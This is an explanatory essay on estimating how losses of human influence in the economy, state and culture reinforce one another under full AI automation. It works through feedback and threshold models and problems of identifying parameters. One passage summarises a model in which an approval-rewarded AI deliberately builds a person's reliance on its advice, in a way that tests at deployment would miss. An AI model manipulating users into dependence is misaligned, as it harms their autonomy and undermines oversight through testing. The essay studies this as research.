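# Estimating how strongly economic, political and cultural influence affect one another under full automation by AI

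## What is a coupling strength, and why is there no record to estimate it from?

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothetical process in which people slowly, and perhaps irreversibly, lose influence over their society as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in work, government and cultural life, without any sudden takeover by machines. A coupling strength is a number for how strongly a loss of influence in one of these areas causes losses in the others, which partly determines how far the process would go. It matters most under full automation, when machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well and as cheaply as people. No society has yet reached that state, so the number has to be estimated from something other than historical data.

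Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and presented it the same year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. By October 2026 it had reached the general news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

### Why losses might spread

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do because people steer them. People do this deliberately, through votes and purchases, and also without trying, because the systems depend on them. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep citizens employed, and one that needs soldiers has to keep some public goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If machines supply the labour and the thinking, the dependence ends, and people can steer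 these systems only by voting and by choosing what to buy.

Losses of human influence in one area would then lead to losses in others. The economy can affect the state when a company that profits from replacing staff spends those profits on lobbying for rules that make further replacement easier. The state affects the economy through regulation. A law that requires a human doctor to sign prescriptions preserves a human job, and repealing the law removes that job. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to give governments unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to organise. Culture in turn affects the state through the media people follow, which affect how they vote. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes links between the economy and culture. People with less economic power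 fund fewer independent news outlets and universities, and cultural narratives shape what consumers demand.

Even the direction of an effect can be unclear. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours the example of a society whose citizens live on a basic income from the state. They could improve their living standards only through activism, by persuading the government to give their group more. Economic loss has made these people dependent on the state, but also more politically active. A modeller would have to decide whether that counts as a loss of political influence and, if so, how large the loss is.

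Kulveit and colleagues make their case in words. They write down no equations and attach no size to any of the links.

### The terms

Human influence is the degree to which people's choices and needs steer the economy, the state or culture. A model of the argument would track how much of this influence people have lost in each domain. It would need parameters, which are quantities the modeller sets before running it. The direct push is the loss that AI causes in a domain before any feedback from other domains, as when a bank replaces its clerks with AI. The coupling strength is how much each unit of loss in one domain adds to the loss in another per unit of time. The restoring rate is how fast institutions and people repair a loss, for instance through a new labour law or a strike.

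In an invented example, people have lost 20% of their influence over the economy and 20% of their influence over the state, and the coupling from economy to state is 0.1 per year. The economic loss then adds 2 percentage points a year to the political loss. If the restoring rate in politics is also 0.1 per year, repair removes 2 points a year and the two effects cancel. With a coupling of 0.15, the political loss would start to grow by 1 point a year, even if nothing reduced people's political influence directly. Differences of this size can determine whether losses settle or keep growing.

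Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model's behaviour agrees with evidence. This requires evidence about human influence, which has no agreed measure.

### What would count as a loss of influence

A coupling strength "per unit of loss" has no numerical value until someone defines the unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as conceptual shorthand, and leaves open how influence is distributed among people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that the concept still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even within military AI. In practice, a modeller has to choose a countable proxy for influence, and each candidate has a flaw.

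| Domain | Stand-in | What it records | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour share | The fraction of national income that goes to workers for their work | People who own capital keep an income, and influence, after wages disappear |
| State | Tax base | How much of the state's revenue comes from people's earnings | A state can live on its citizens' taxes and still ignore them |
| State | Policy responsiveness | How often policy moves towards what citizens say they want | A state that shapes opinion can follow it at no cost |
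| Culture | Share of content made by people | The fraction of new text, images and music with a human maker | Audiences can still steer what machines make by choosing what to watch |

The flaw in using the labour share to measure people's economic influence is serious enough to change the estimated coupling. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sceptic, points out that if machines earn no wages, all income becomes capital income, and by default people own the capital. In an invented example, the labour share falls from 60% to 30% of national income and policy responsiveness falls by a tenth. Measured by labour share, people have lost half their economic influence. If that loss caused the whole political decline, each 1% loss of economic influence reduced political influence by 0.2%. But the share of income that reaches any human being hasn't changed, so by that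 measure people have lost no economic influence. The political decline must then have some other cause, and the example can't be used to estimate a coupling.

Researchers have so far measured what is practical to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses real conversations with AI assistants for what it calls situational disempowerment, which includes cases where a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate. This aspect of individual empowerment was chosen because it is tractable to study. The paper finds a growing potential for disempowerment in user feedback data, though the causes are uncertain. This is evidence about individuals, and inferring from it how a culture or a state is steered would require a further theory. Sahoo proposes institutional indicators, including how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations. A falling rate could mean that officials have given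 up or that the recommendations have improved.

### What history leaves out

Even if researchers agreed on a stand-in and reconstructed it for the past two centuries, the data would cover only partial automation. When machines took over weaving or bookkeeping, other tasks still needed people and new ones appeared. Employers still needed workers, governments needed voters or at least taxpayers, and armies needed soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues note that even states that seized property, revoked rights or committed genocide still relied on people. That reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to support basic needs. Estimating a coupling under full automation directly would require data from societies that no longer relied on people, and there are none.

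The record includes measurements of small steps toward automation. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%. This is close to a direct push in the economy, at a time when people still did most tasks. It doesn't show how politics or culture responds to those losses, and even the economic figures might not hold after full automation.

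### Where existing models get their numbers

Some modellers simply choose. Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues (2025), in *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation*, describe the fraction x of work tasks that machines perform with the equation

dx/dt = α(1 − x) − βx

where α is the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks and β is the rate at which new tasks for people appear. The fraction stops changing when the flows balance, at x = α/(α + β). With α = 0.10 and β = 0.05 per year, that is 66.7%, and Alpay and colleagues conclude that the long-run outcome is a stable partnership in which people keep about a third of the tasks. They are open about the rates, which they call "not empirically derived". But the ratio of the rates settles the result entirely. Swap the values and machines end up with a third of the tasks; set β to zero and they end up with all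 of them. Full automation is a state in which machines could also do the new tasks, so β is the very number in dispute.

Illustrative numbers can also come to look like measurements as they pass from one model to the next. Later in the same paper, Alpay and colleagues build a more detailed version of their model with parameters such as 1.3704 and 0.04336. They chose these values to reproduce about 10% automation in 2025 and about 60% in 2045, targets they took from their own earlier simulations.

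Kandasamy draws on published estimates instead. The Human Utility Factor is a welfare index that multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability, and one of its main results is a threshold for redistribution. The threshold concerns the share of the working hours saved through automation that people get back as time for family and rest. Below it, no amount of automation improves welfare. The formula is

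threshold = 1 − φ(1 − G) / (κδ + φ(1 − G))

where φ is the productivity gain, G the initial Gini coefficient (a measure of income inequality from 0 to 1), κ the sensitivity of inequality to automation and δ the rate at which owners of capital capture the gains. Kandasamy's baseline values, with the United States' Gini coefficient of 0.41, give a threshold of about 0.24. Doubling κ from 0.02 to 0.04 raises it to about 0.38. For the simulations, in which artificial agents representing government and industry adjust κ and δ, Kandasamy reports a threshold near 0.42.

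Much therefore depends on κ, and Kandasamy acknowledges as a limitation that its value changes. The analytical model holds its parameters fixed, while in reality they "co-evolve". Automation shifts the labour share, and rising inequality feeds political instability that constrains later automation. The published estimates supply values for the economic terms, but the analytical model omits this feedback loop between the economy and the state.

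Models that put numbers on such links tend to set them by scenario. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026), a model of social instability, has a coefficient for each interaction between its variables. For its "collapse-like" scenario, it sets the destabilising coefficients between 0.15 and 0.18 and the stabilising ones between 0.020 and 0.030, and lengthens the delay in the responses. The instability index crosses its threshold by the tenth time step. This shows that strong couplings can produce a collapse in the model, but the coefficients themselves define the scenario. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026) instead infers links between social systems from data, but treats them only as "structural tendencies", whose effects depend on institutions and politics.

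Sahoo borrows numbers from related subjects. In the model, human decision-making capacity shrinks by up to 8% a year as institutions delegate decisions to AI, and by another 9% a year when the capacity lies unused. Sahoo bases the 8% on studies of outsourcing and privatisation, including one of British prisons, and on experiments in which people relied on AI and became worse at correcting it. Sahoo uses some of this evidence loosely. In the experiments, the loss was 10–15% a month, which compounds to 72–86% a year, yet Sahoo counts them as support for an annual rate of 10–15%. In the model, capacity reaches a point of no return after 8–12 years at the fastest rates Sahoo tries, 15–20 at the baseline rates and 40–50 at the slowest. The paper describes the links between economy, politics and culture but gives no coefficients for them.

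### What the critics dispute

Sahoo's capacity equation has no restoring rate. Capacity can only fall or stay level, so the equation builds in a long decline whatever rates one picks. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that in gradual scenarios in general, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only ever reinforces the risk and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. As examples of opposition, Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, the Swing Riots against threshing machines in 1830–1834, and recent strikes by writers over AI. Institutions also differ between the United States, the European Union and China, so a single coupling for "society" would average over places that may change in different ways.

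The complaint is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider people using state power and cultural attitudes to defend their economic position, but expect companies' growing influence to weaken those defences. They predict that the restoring rate will fall as losses grow, while Jedlička thinks it could rise as people notice what is happening. Neither side estimates the rate. Each view has some historical support, since resistance to machines was common but, as Jedlička grants, the direct effect of the early riots was often short-lived.

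*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection. Its author finds the argument convincing only if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users do not share, or if power ends up with a few people. Owners of capital would stay rich after wages vanish, and their spending would continue to shape culture. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would have few others to coordinate with. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

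Much of this concerns the direct push. If people as a group keep their wealth, there is little economic loss to pass on, however strong the coupling. According to the same notes, very anti-human cultures could evolve if people had already lost their economic position and legal protections, which implies a coupling. The notes also describe as plausible a case where most people lose influence in this way while a small elite keeps it. The couplings could therefore be strong for people who live on wages and weak for people who own capital, and a model that tracks "human influence" as one quantity would miss this difference.

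Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, rejects the idea that solving alignment removes most of the danger. He counts gradual disempowerment as a major problem even in worlds that would have survived the other threats from AI. The sceptic's notes frame the disagreement as whether competition between companies and between states would be stronger than the combined pull of aligned AI, formal authority and human wealth. The sceptic guesses that it would not, and asks for an analysis of how strong the competitive incentives would be.

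## How can a small difference in coupling reverse the conclusion?

Whether competition would outweigh human wealth and authority depends partly on rates. With feedback, the outcome need not change in proportion to these rates, so a small error in them can matter a lot. In a model with three equations, one for each domain, raising each coupling from 0.045 to 0.055 per year can turn a forecast in which people keep half their influence into one in which they keep none.

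### The three-domain model

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the fractions of human influence that people have lost over the economy, the state and culture. Each fraction changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = s_i + Σ_j k_ij x_j − r_i x_i

where s_i is the direct push in domain i, k_ij is the coupling strength from domain j to domain i, and r_i is the restoring rate. The sum runs over the other two domains. The model is linear, so doubling every loss doubles both the feedback and the repair. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

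Losses stop changing when repair balances the push and the feedback in every domain. Dividing that balance by r_i gives the resting point:

x_i = s_i/r_i + Σ_j (k_ij/r_i) x_j

The term s_i/r_i is the loss that the direct push would sustain by itself. The ratio k_ij/r_i is the relative coupling, written g when it is the same for every pair of domains.

Suppose the domains are alike, with r = 0.1 and s = 0.005 per year. AI then removes half a percentage point of influence a year, and institutions repair a tenth of whatever loss has built up. The push alone would sustain a loss of 5%. But each domain also receives g × 5% from each of the other two, so the first round of feedback adds 2g × 5%, the next adds (2g)² × 5%, and so on. The multiplier 2g is the loop gain: the size of the effect that returns after one round, relative to the effect that started it. At g = 0.4 the contributions are 5,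 4, 3.2, 2.56 and so on, which add up to 25 points. For any g below 0.5,

lasting loss = 0.05 / (1 − 2g)

| Relative coupling g | Coupling per year | Loop gain | Lasting loss in each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.475 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 0.5 or more | 0.05 or more | 1 or more | No resting point |

Raising g from 0.2 to 0.25 adds less than 2 percentage points to the lasting loss, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.45 adds 25. Between 0.475 and 0.5 the formula gives a loss of more than 100%, which in practice means the loss is already total. At g = 0.55 each round of feedback is larger than the one before, and people have lost everything after about 110 years. At g = 0.45 they have lost a third by then and eventually lose half. After ten years the losses are 5.3% at g = 0.55 and 4.8% at g = 0.45, so the two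 cases are hard to tell apart early.

When the couplings differ, the loop gain is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries k_ij/r_i. It is the factor by which one round of feedback multiplies the losses when their proportions stay the same. If the loop gain is below 1, the rounds shrink and the losses settle, but at 1 or above there is no stable level for them to settle at.

A strong coupling therefore can't make losses grow without limit unless other couplings lead back to where it started. If the relative coupling from economy to state is 2 and there are no other couplings, the largest eigenvalue is zero, and the economic loss causes a large but finite political loss. With a return coupling of 0.2 from state to economy, the largest eigenvalue is √(2 × 0.2), or 0.63, which is below 1, so losses shrink as they feed back. With a return coupling of 0.6, it is 1.10, and losses grow.

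Loops that are safe separately can also become unsafe when combined. At g = 0.55, any two domains have a gain of 0.55 and settle, but all three together have a gain of 1.1 and do not. Someone who studied only the economy and the state would wrongly conclude that the whole system settles. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds something similar for economic growth. In its model, research sectors help one another in one loop, and higher output pays for more research in another. Growth explodes if the two loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors is enough to produce a singularity within six years.

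### Why the range of outcomes has a long tail

Climate scientists have argued over the same formula. Climate sensitivity is the lasting warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It would be about 1.2°C without feedbacks and is 1.2/(1 − f) with them, where the feedback factor f corresponds to the loop gain. As an illustration, Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used a bell curve for f centred on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of climate models. The central value gives 3.4°C of warming, while a value one standard deviation lower gives 2.5°C and one standard deviation higher gives 5.5°C. Symmetrical uncertainty in f therefore produces a lopsided range of warming, with a long tail of high values.

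In the three-domain model, an estimate of 0.4 for g, give or take 0.05, gives a lasting loss of 25%, with a range from 17% to 50%. If the margin is 0.1, the range starts at 12.5% and has no upper limit. Roe and Baker could dismiss feedback factors of 1 or more as unphysical, but nobody has comparable grounds for dismissing them in a fully automated society.

*Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable* (Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau, 2009) argues that learning more about the individual feedbacks would narrow the forecast, which is encouraging for anyone trying to estimate couplings. Roe and Baker had concluded that it would do little, but they used an odd measure of uncertainty, the probability of warming between 4.5 and 8°C, which stays near 18–20% when the standard deviation of f falls from 0.20 to 0.10. By ordinary measures of spread, the uncertainty about warming shrinks almost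 in proportion to the uncertainty about f. Hannart and colleagues do accept that feedback amplifies errors. For small errors, the spread in the outcome is proportional to 1/(1 − f)², so an error in g changes the outcome nine times as much at g = 0.4 as at g = 0.2.

### When the coupling bends

The linear model has an obvious defect: once the loop gain reaches 1, nothing in the equations stops losses from passing 100%. Real couplings would probably bend. A small economic loss might hardly affect politics, because unions and voters still have the means to defend themselves. A larger one would weaken those defences, and near total loss there would be little left to lose. For three identical domains, one curve with this shape is

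dx/dt = s − 0.1x + 0.11x²/(0.25 + x²)

The last term is the feedback from the other two domains. It adds 0.4 percentage points a year when the loss is 10%, 1.5 points when it is 20% and 7.9 points when it is 80%. It then levels off, reaching 8.8 points at 100%.

With s = 0.005 as before, the equation has stable resting points near 0.07 and 0.88, separated by a threshold near 0.19. If a society has lost 18% of its influence, the loss shrinks to about 7%, but if it has lost 20%, the loss grows to about 88% with the same parameters.

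As the direct push s grows, the low state rises and the threshold falls until they meet at a loss of about 13%, when s is roughly 0.006. Above that value both disappear, and the only remaining resting point is a loss near 90%. Increasing the push by about a fifth therefore turns a lasting loss of 7% into one of about 90%. A change like this in the number or stability of a system's resting points is called a bifurcation.

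In the model, the loss is "irreversible" in the sense that removing its cause does not bring people back to where they started. If s goes back to 0.005, a society in the high state still has a loss of 88%. Even if AI stops taking influence from people altogether, the loss stays near 78%. The high state disappears only if s falls below about −0.005. For that to happen, some new force would have to return influence to people, on top of ordinary repair, slightly faster than AI was taking it when the loss was still 7%.

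The loop gain now also varies with the current loss, because it depends on how steep the feedback curve is at that point. It is about 0.6 in the low state and about 1.3 at the threshold. A researcher who measured the gain while losses were small would find a stable society and see no sign of the other state.

### Thresholds in published models

Researchers have derived thresholds of several kinds in models of politics, personal reliance on AI and the labour market.

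*Threshold Dynamics of Voter Radicalization on the Probability Simplex* (Omelchenko, 2026) models voters who move between a centrist camp and two radical ones. Growth in one radical camp also drives some centrists to the other. As in the three-domain model, whether the radical camps persist depends on whether the largest eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds 1. The matrix here contains the recruitment rates divided by the rates at which voters return to the centre. But crossing the threshold has a much milder effect than in the three-domain model. The centre keeps a share of one divided by the eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue of 1.05 leaves the radicals with about 5% of the vote and an eigenvalue of 2 leaves them with half.

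Omelchenko proves that this basic version cannot produce an irreversible decline of the centre, but that an extended version with disengaged voters and two kinds of crisis can. Some crises only move voters between groups, while others permanently change the model's rates, for example by lowering trust in institutions. Several permanent changes can together cross the threshold even if each is too small to do so alone. Radical support then rises in steps, a pattern Omelchenko sees in the vote for Germany's AfD, which grew from 4.7% in 2013 to 20.8% in 2025. However, Omelchenko assumes that the changes are permanent and does not calibrate the model to those elections.

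In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), the threshold comes from a decision by the AI. The model tracks ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. In each round, ε grows by η(1 − ε), where η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and shrinks by δε as the habit fades. This equation has the same form as Alpay and colleagues' equation for automated tasks, and for a fixed η it has a single resting point. But here the AI chooses η. If its reward is the person's approval in each round, building reliance sacrifices some reward early and makes up for it only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the AI's best policy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. A test of the AI's influence on the day of deployment would miss this, because the incentive depends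 on how long people keep using it.

The model in *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) comes closest to the bent curve. Firms in a local service economy either keep a full human team with AI assistance or replace part of the team. Human teams earn more from each extra unit of demand, while automation saves wages. Local customers spend those wages, so if many firms automate, demand falls and the remaining human teams no longer cover their cost. For some parameter values, the economy has two stable states, one with human teams everywhere and one with automation everywhere, with an unstable tipping point between them.

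In an invented example with fixed wages, workers spend half their wages locally, outside demand equals 70% of the full wage bill, and human teams earn an extra 0.5 per unit of demand. The tipping point is the share of firms with full teams above which the other firms find it profitable to rebuild theirs. It is 20% if automation replaces 50% of a team, and 64% if automation replaces 55%. An economy in which half the firms have full teams therefore recovers if automation replaces 50% of a team, but automates completely if it replaces 55%.

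Those calculations assume that firms look only at current profits. Banerjee and Wang find that when firms look ahead, a range of starting points can lead to either outcome, depending on what firms expect one another to do. Within that range, knowing every coupling exactly would not be enough to predict the outcome.

### A loop gain estimated from data

Economists have tried to estimate the strength of one feedback loop in AI. AI companies use their systems for AI research, which produces better systems, which do more research. Whether this can accelerate without extra computing hardware or staff depends on the returns to research effort, r. This is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It measures AI progress, not human influence, but the critical value is again 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*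 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady pace if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), whose central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are wide: 0.38 to 2.71, 0.73 to 2.09, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last is entirely above 1. At the average of the central estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the previous one, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. If diminishing returns dominated by the same margin, each doubling would take about 31% longer than the last.

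Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the condition in two. AI has to become cheaper to run on the research tasks it can already do, and it has to take over new tasks fast enough that the remaining human work does not become a bottleneck. The return on each must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing the yearly growth of AI's efficiency, 0.92 in logarithmic units, by the yearly growth of research staff, 0.86. This gives 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for new tasks is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

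When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the ranges only span the published evidence. The earlier estimates of r that Tadepalli collects also range widely, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

The true value could lie on either side of these figures. Computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover, and some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have needed the extra hardware, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that some analyses use overly conservative figures for software progress and ignore innovations that work well only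 at large scale.

Several research groups study this loop, yearly data exist on its inputs and outputs, and some of these have agreed units, but the evidence is still consistent with r being above or below 1. The couplings between economy, state and culture have none of these advantages.

### Does the threshold come from the equations?

A sceptic can object that a modeller who writes down a feedback loop has already assumed how it will behave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that positive feedback in AI research doesn't imply runaway growth, and that a diagram of a loop doesn't specify how growth will proceed. Chan and colleagues also accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will reach physical limits.

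In *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2010) made a sharper version of this objection to Roe and Baker. They argued that the warming becomes infinite at f = 1 because Roe and Baker treated a curved relationship as a straight line, dropping the term in the square of the temperature change. When Zaliapin and Ghil restored that term, the warming at f = 1 was finite and the lopsidedness rapidly disappeared. Roe and Baker had examined nonlinear effects and found them too small to matter, but Zaliapin and Ghil showed that the calculation behind that finding had made the problem linear again.

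The illustrative models are open to the same criticism. A loop gain just above 1 leads to total loss in the linear version but to a radical vote of a few per cent in Omelchenko's model. The irreversibility of the bent version is also sensitive to small changes. With the direct push at zero, raising the restoring rate from 0.10 to just over 0.11 removes the high state.

The choice of equation also matters with real data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of a production function to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from not at all to fairly easily. Chan and colleagues read the evidence as ruling out a software-driven intelligence explosion if experiments need ever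 more computing power as AI models grow, and as leaving it open otherwise.

The objection is right about the linear model near its critical value, but it does not rule out real thresholds. Zaliapin and Ghil's own climate model, which includes the way ice reflects sunlight, has two tipping points and two stable climates, the present one and a frozen "snowball Earth". In this model, a small disturbance can cause a large change only near a tipping point. They trust the result because models that represent the ice effect with differently shaped curves also produce it, as do far more detailed climate models.

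A modeller of human influence can apply the same test by changing the shape of the coupling and checking which conclusions still hold. In both the linear and nonlinear versions, the lasting loss rises increasingly fast as the system nears its critical point. Only the nonlinear version has a second stable state, where the system stays after whatever pushed it there is gone. Climate modellers can check the shape of their curve against the physics of ice, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how political influence responds to economic loss, so the shape of the coupling is as uncertain as its size.

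## Could the available data identify the couplings at all?

Even if researchers settled the shape of the coupling and agreed on how to measure human influence, they might not be able to tell how strong the couplings are. This is because a strong coupling with fast repair can produce exactly the same losses as a weak coupling with slow repair.

### Two societies with the same record

In the symmetric three-domain model, where the domains are alike and start out equal, all three losses follow a single path x:

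dx/dt = s − r(1 − 2g)x

The restoring rate r and the relative coupling g affect this path only through the product r(1 − 2g), which is the repair that remains after feedback undoes part of it. Any two pairs of values with the same product fit every possible record of x equally well. Here are two such pairs, both with a direct push of 0.005 per year.

| | Fast-repair society | Slow-repair society |
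|---|---|---|
| Restoring rate r | 0.1 per year | 0.02 per year |
| Relative coupling g | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Coupling strength | 0.045 per year | 0.005 per year |
| Net repair r(1 − 2g) | 0.01 per year | 0.01 per year |
| Lasting loss | 50% | 50% |
| Lasting loss after halving every coupling | 9% | 33% |

The couplings in the two societies differ ninefold, but the losses are identical in every year until someone changes the couplings. A government that halved them, perhaps by restricting lobbying and protecting independent media, would almost solve the problem in the fast-repair society. In the slow-repair society, people would still lose a third of their influence, so the government would do better to look for ways to speed up repair as well.

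The gap arises because half of a strong coupling is more than half of a weak one. If the reform instead cut each coupling by a fixed 0.0025 per year, the lasting loss would be 33% in both societies. But a law that blocks half of all lobbying removes a share of a coupling, and the record doesn't show how large that share is in absolute terms. Early COVID-19 models had a similar problem, since the first epidemic curves fitted opposite accounts of how far the virus had already spread.

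### Perfect data and real data

A parameter is identifiable if different values would lead to different data. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, error-free data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data that researchers can actually get would determine it precisely enough. r and g are structurally unidentifiable from the shared path alone, so a longer record or a better survey can't separate them.

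A parameter can also pass the structural test but fail the practical one. If researchers already knew that r was 0.1, perfect data would be enough to estimate s and g. But a society with s = 0.005 and g = 0.45 would at first look almost the same as one with s = 0.0048 and g = 0.49. Over the first ten years, their losses never differ by more than about 0.05 percentage points, which no survey of political influence could detect. Yet people eventually lose half their influence in the first society and all of it in the second. Collecting data over a longer period would help, because after a century the losses are 32% and 44%.

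Preston and colleagues recommend testing the estimation method on simulated data. The modeller picks parameter values, simulates a record with realistic errors, and tries to recover the values from that record alone. If the method can't recover couplings that the modeller chose, it won't recover real ones. Anyone who builds a model of human influence could run this test before collecting any data.

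### Profile likelihood

A more systematic test comes from Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*. It examines one parameter at a time:

1. Find the parameter values that fit the data best. The misfit is the sum of the squared gaps between model and data, each gap divided by its measurement error.
2. Move one parameter a little away from its best value and hold it there.
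3. Adjust all the other parameters to make the misfit as small as possible again, and record the result.
4. Repeat this over a wide range of values, which gives a curve of misfit against the chosen parameter.
5. Compare the curve with a threshold. For a 95% confidence interval on a single parameter, the threshold is 3.84 above the lowest misfit.

If the curve crosses the threshold on both sides, the crossings mark the ends of the confidence interval. A completely flat curve means the parameter is structurally unidentifiable. If the curve has a lowest point but stays under the threshold on at least one side, the parameter is practically unidentifiable, and the data may set a lower limit on it but no upper limit.

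The curve for the relative coupling g in the symmetric model is flat. If the modeller holds g at 0.1, setting r to 0.0125 restores a perfect fit. So does setting r to 0.05 when g is 0.4, or to 0.5 when g is 0.49. A record of losses that are levelling off therefore rules out values of g from 0.5 upwards but does not distinguish between lower values. The matching values of r also show which combination of g and r the data do fix, and Raue and colleagues also use the method to find such combinations.

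Raue and colleagues applied it to a model of how a hormone signal reaches a cell's nucleus. Four of the seven parameters had flat curves, because the experiments had measured protein levels in arbitrary units. A fifth, the rate at which a protein enters the nucleus, had a lower limit but no upper one. Repeating the measurements more accurately would not have removed the flat curves. In a simulation, they added one measurement of an absolute concentration and one of the ratio between two forms of the protein. This removed all the flat curves, although one of the four parameters was still practically unidentifiable.

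Human influence has no agreed unit either. An arbitrary scale makes the individual couplings arbitrary, but it leaves the loop gain unchanged provided that the stand-in is proportional to the influence it represents. In the earlier example, the relative coupling was 2 from economy to state and 0.2 from state to economy. If researchers record political losses on a scale that makes them look half as large, the couplings become 1 and 0.4, but their product is still 0.4 and the loop gain is still 0.63.

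### Loose parameters and tight predictions

Most parameters in large models are neither fixed precisely by the data nor left completely open. The Fisher information matrix measures where they fall. For parameters θ_i and θ_j its entry is

I_ij = Σ_n (1/σ_n²) (∂y_n/∂θ_i) (∂y_n/∂θ_j)

where y_n is the model's prediction for data point n and σ_n is the measurement error. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction, meaning a combination of parameter changes, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the predictions respond to a step in that direction. The uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another, the data leave its direction a thousand times less certain.

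Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small ones are called sloppy. A model is sloppy if its eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, usually without a clear gap between the important and the unimportant ones. In the fast-repair society, raising r by 0.002 and g by 0.001 together leaves the net repair almost unchanged, and that direction has an eigenvalue of zero.

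Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division and daily biological rhythms. All 17 were sloppy, and in all but one the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. They calculated that even if a model were exactly right and were fitted to a hundred data points for every parameter, each accurate to 10%, many parameters in most of the models would still be uncertain by more than 100%.

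One of the 17, a model of how cells respond to growth factors, had 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points. Every parameter's 95% confidence interval spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model gave tight predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The data had fixed the few stiff combinations of parameters that those predictions depended on.

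Measuring the parameters one by one worked much less well. For one prediction that involved 24 parameters, Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that experimenters would have to measure every one to within about 25% to match the precision of the overall fit. Leaving one unmeasured, and guessing it to within a factor of 1,000, could make the prediction useless. A model of human influence that takes each coupling from a different literature, as Kandasamy did with economic parameters, could fail in the same way.

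A fitted model can predict well without precise values for the couplings only if the prediction depends on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015, *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*). A forecast of losses under unchanged policy meets this condition, because the net repair determines both the record and the forecast. A forecast of what happens after a reform halves the couplings doesn't meet it, and the lasting loss ranges from almost nothing to 50% across the pairs of r and g that fit the record. Preston and colleagues warn more generally that parameters that don't matter under the fitted conditions can become critical when a model is used under other conditions.

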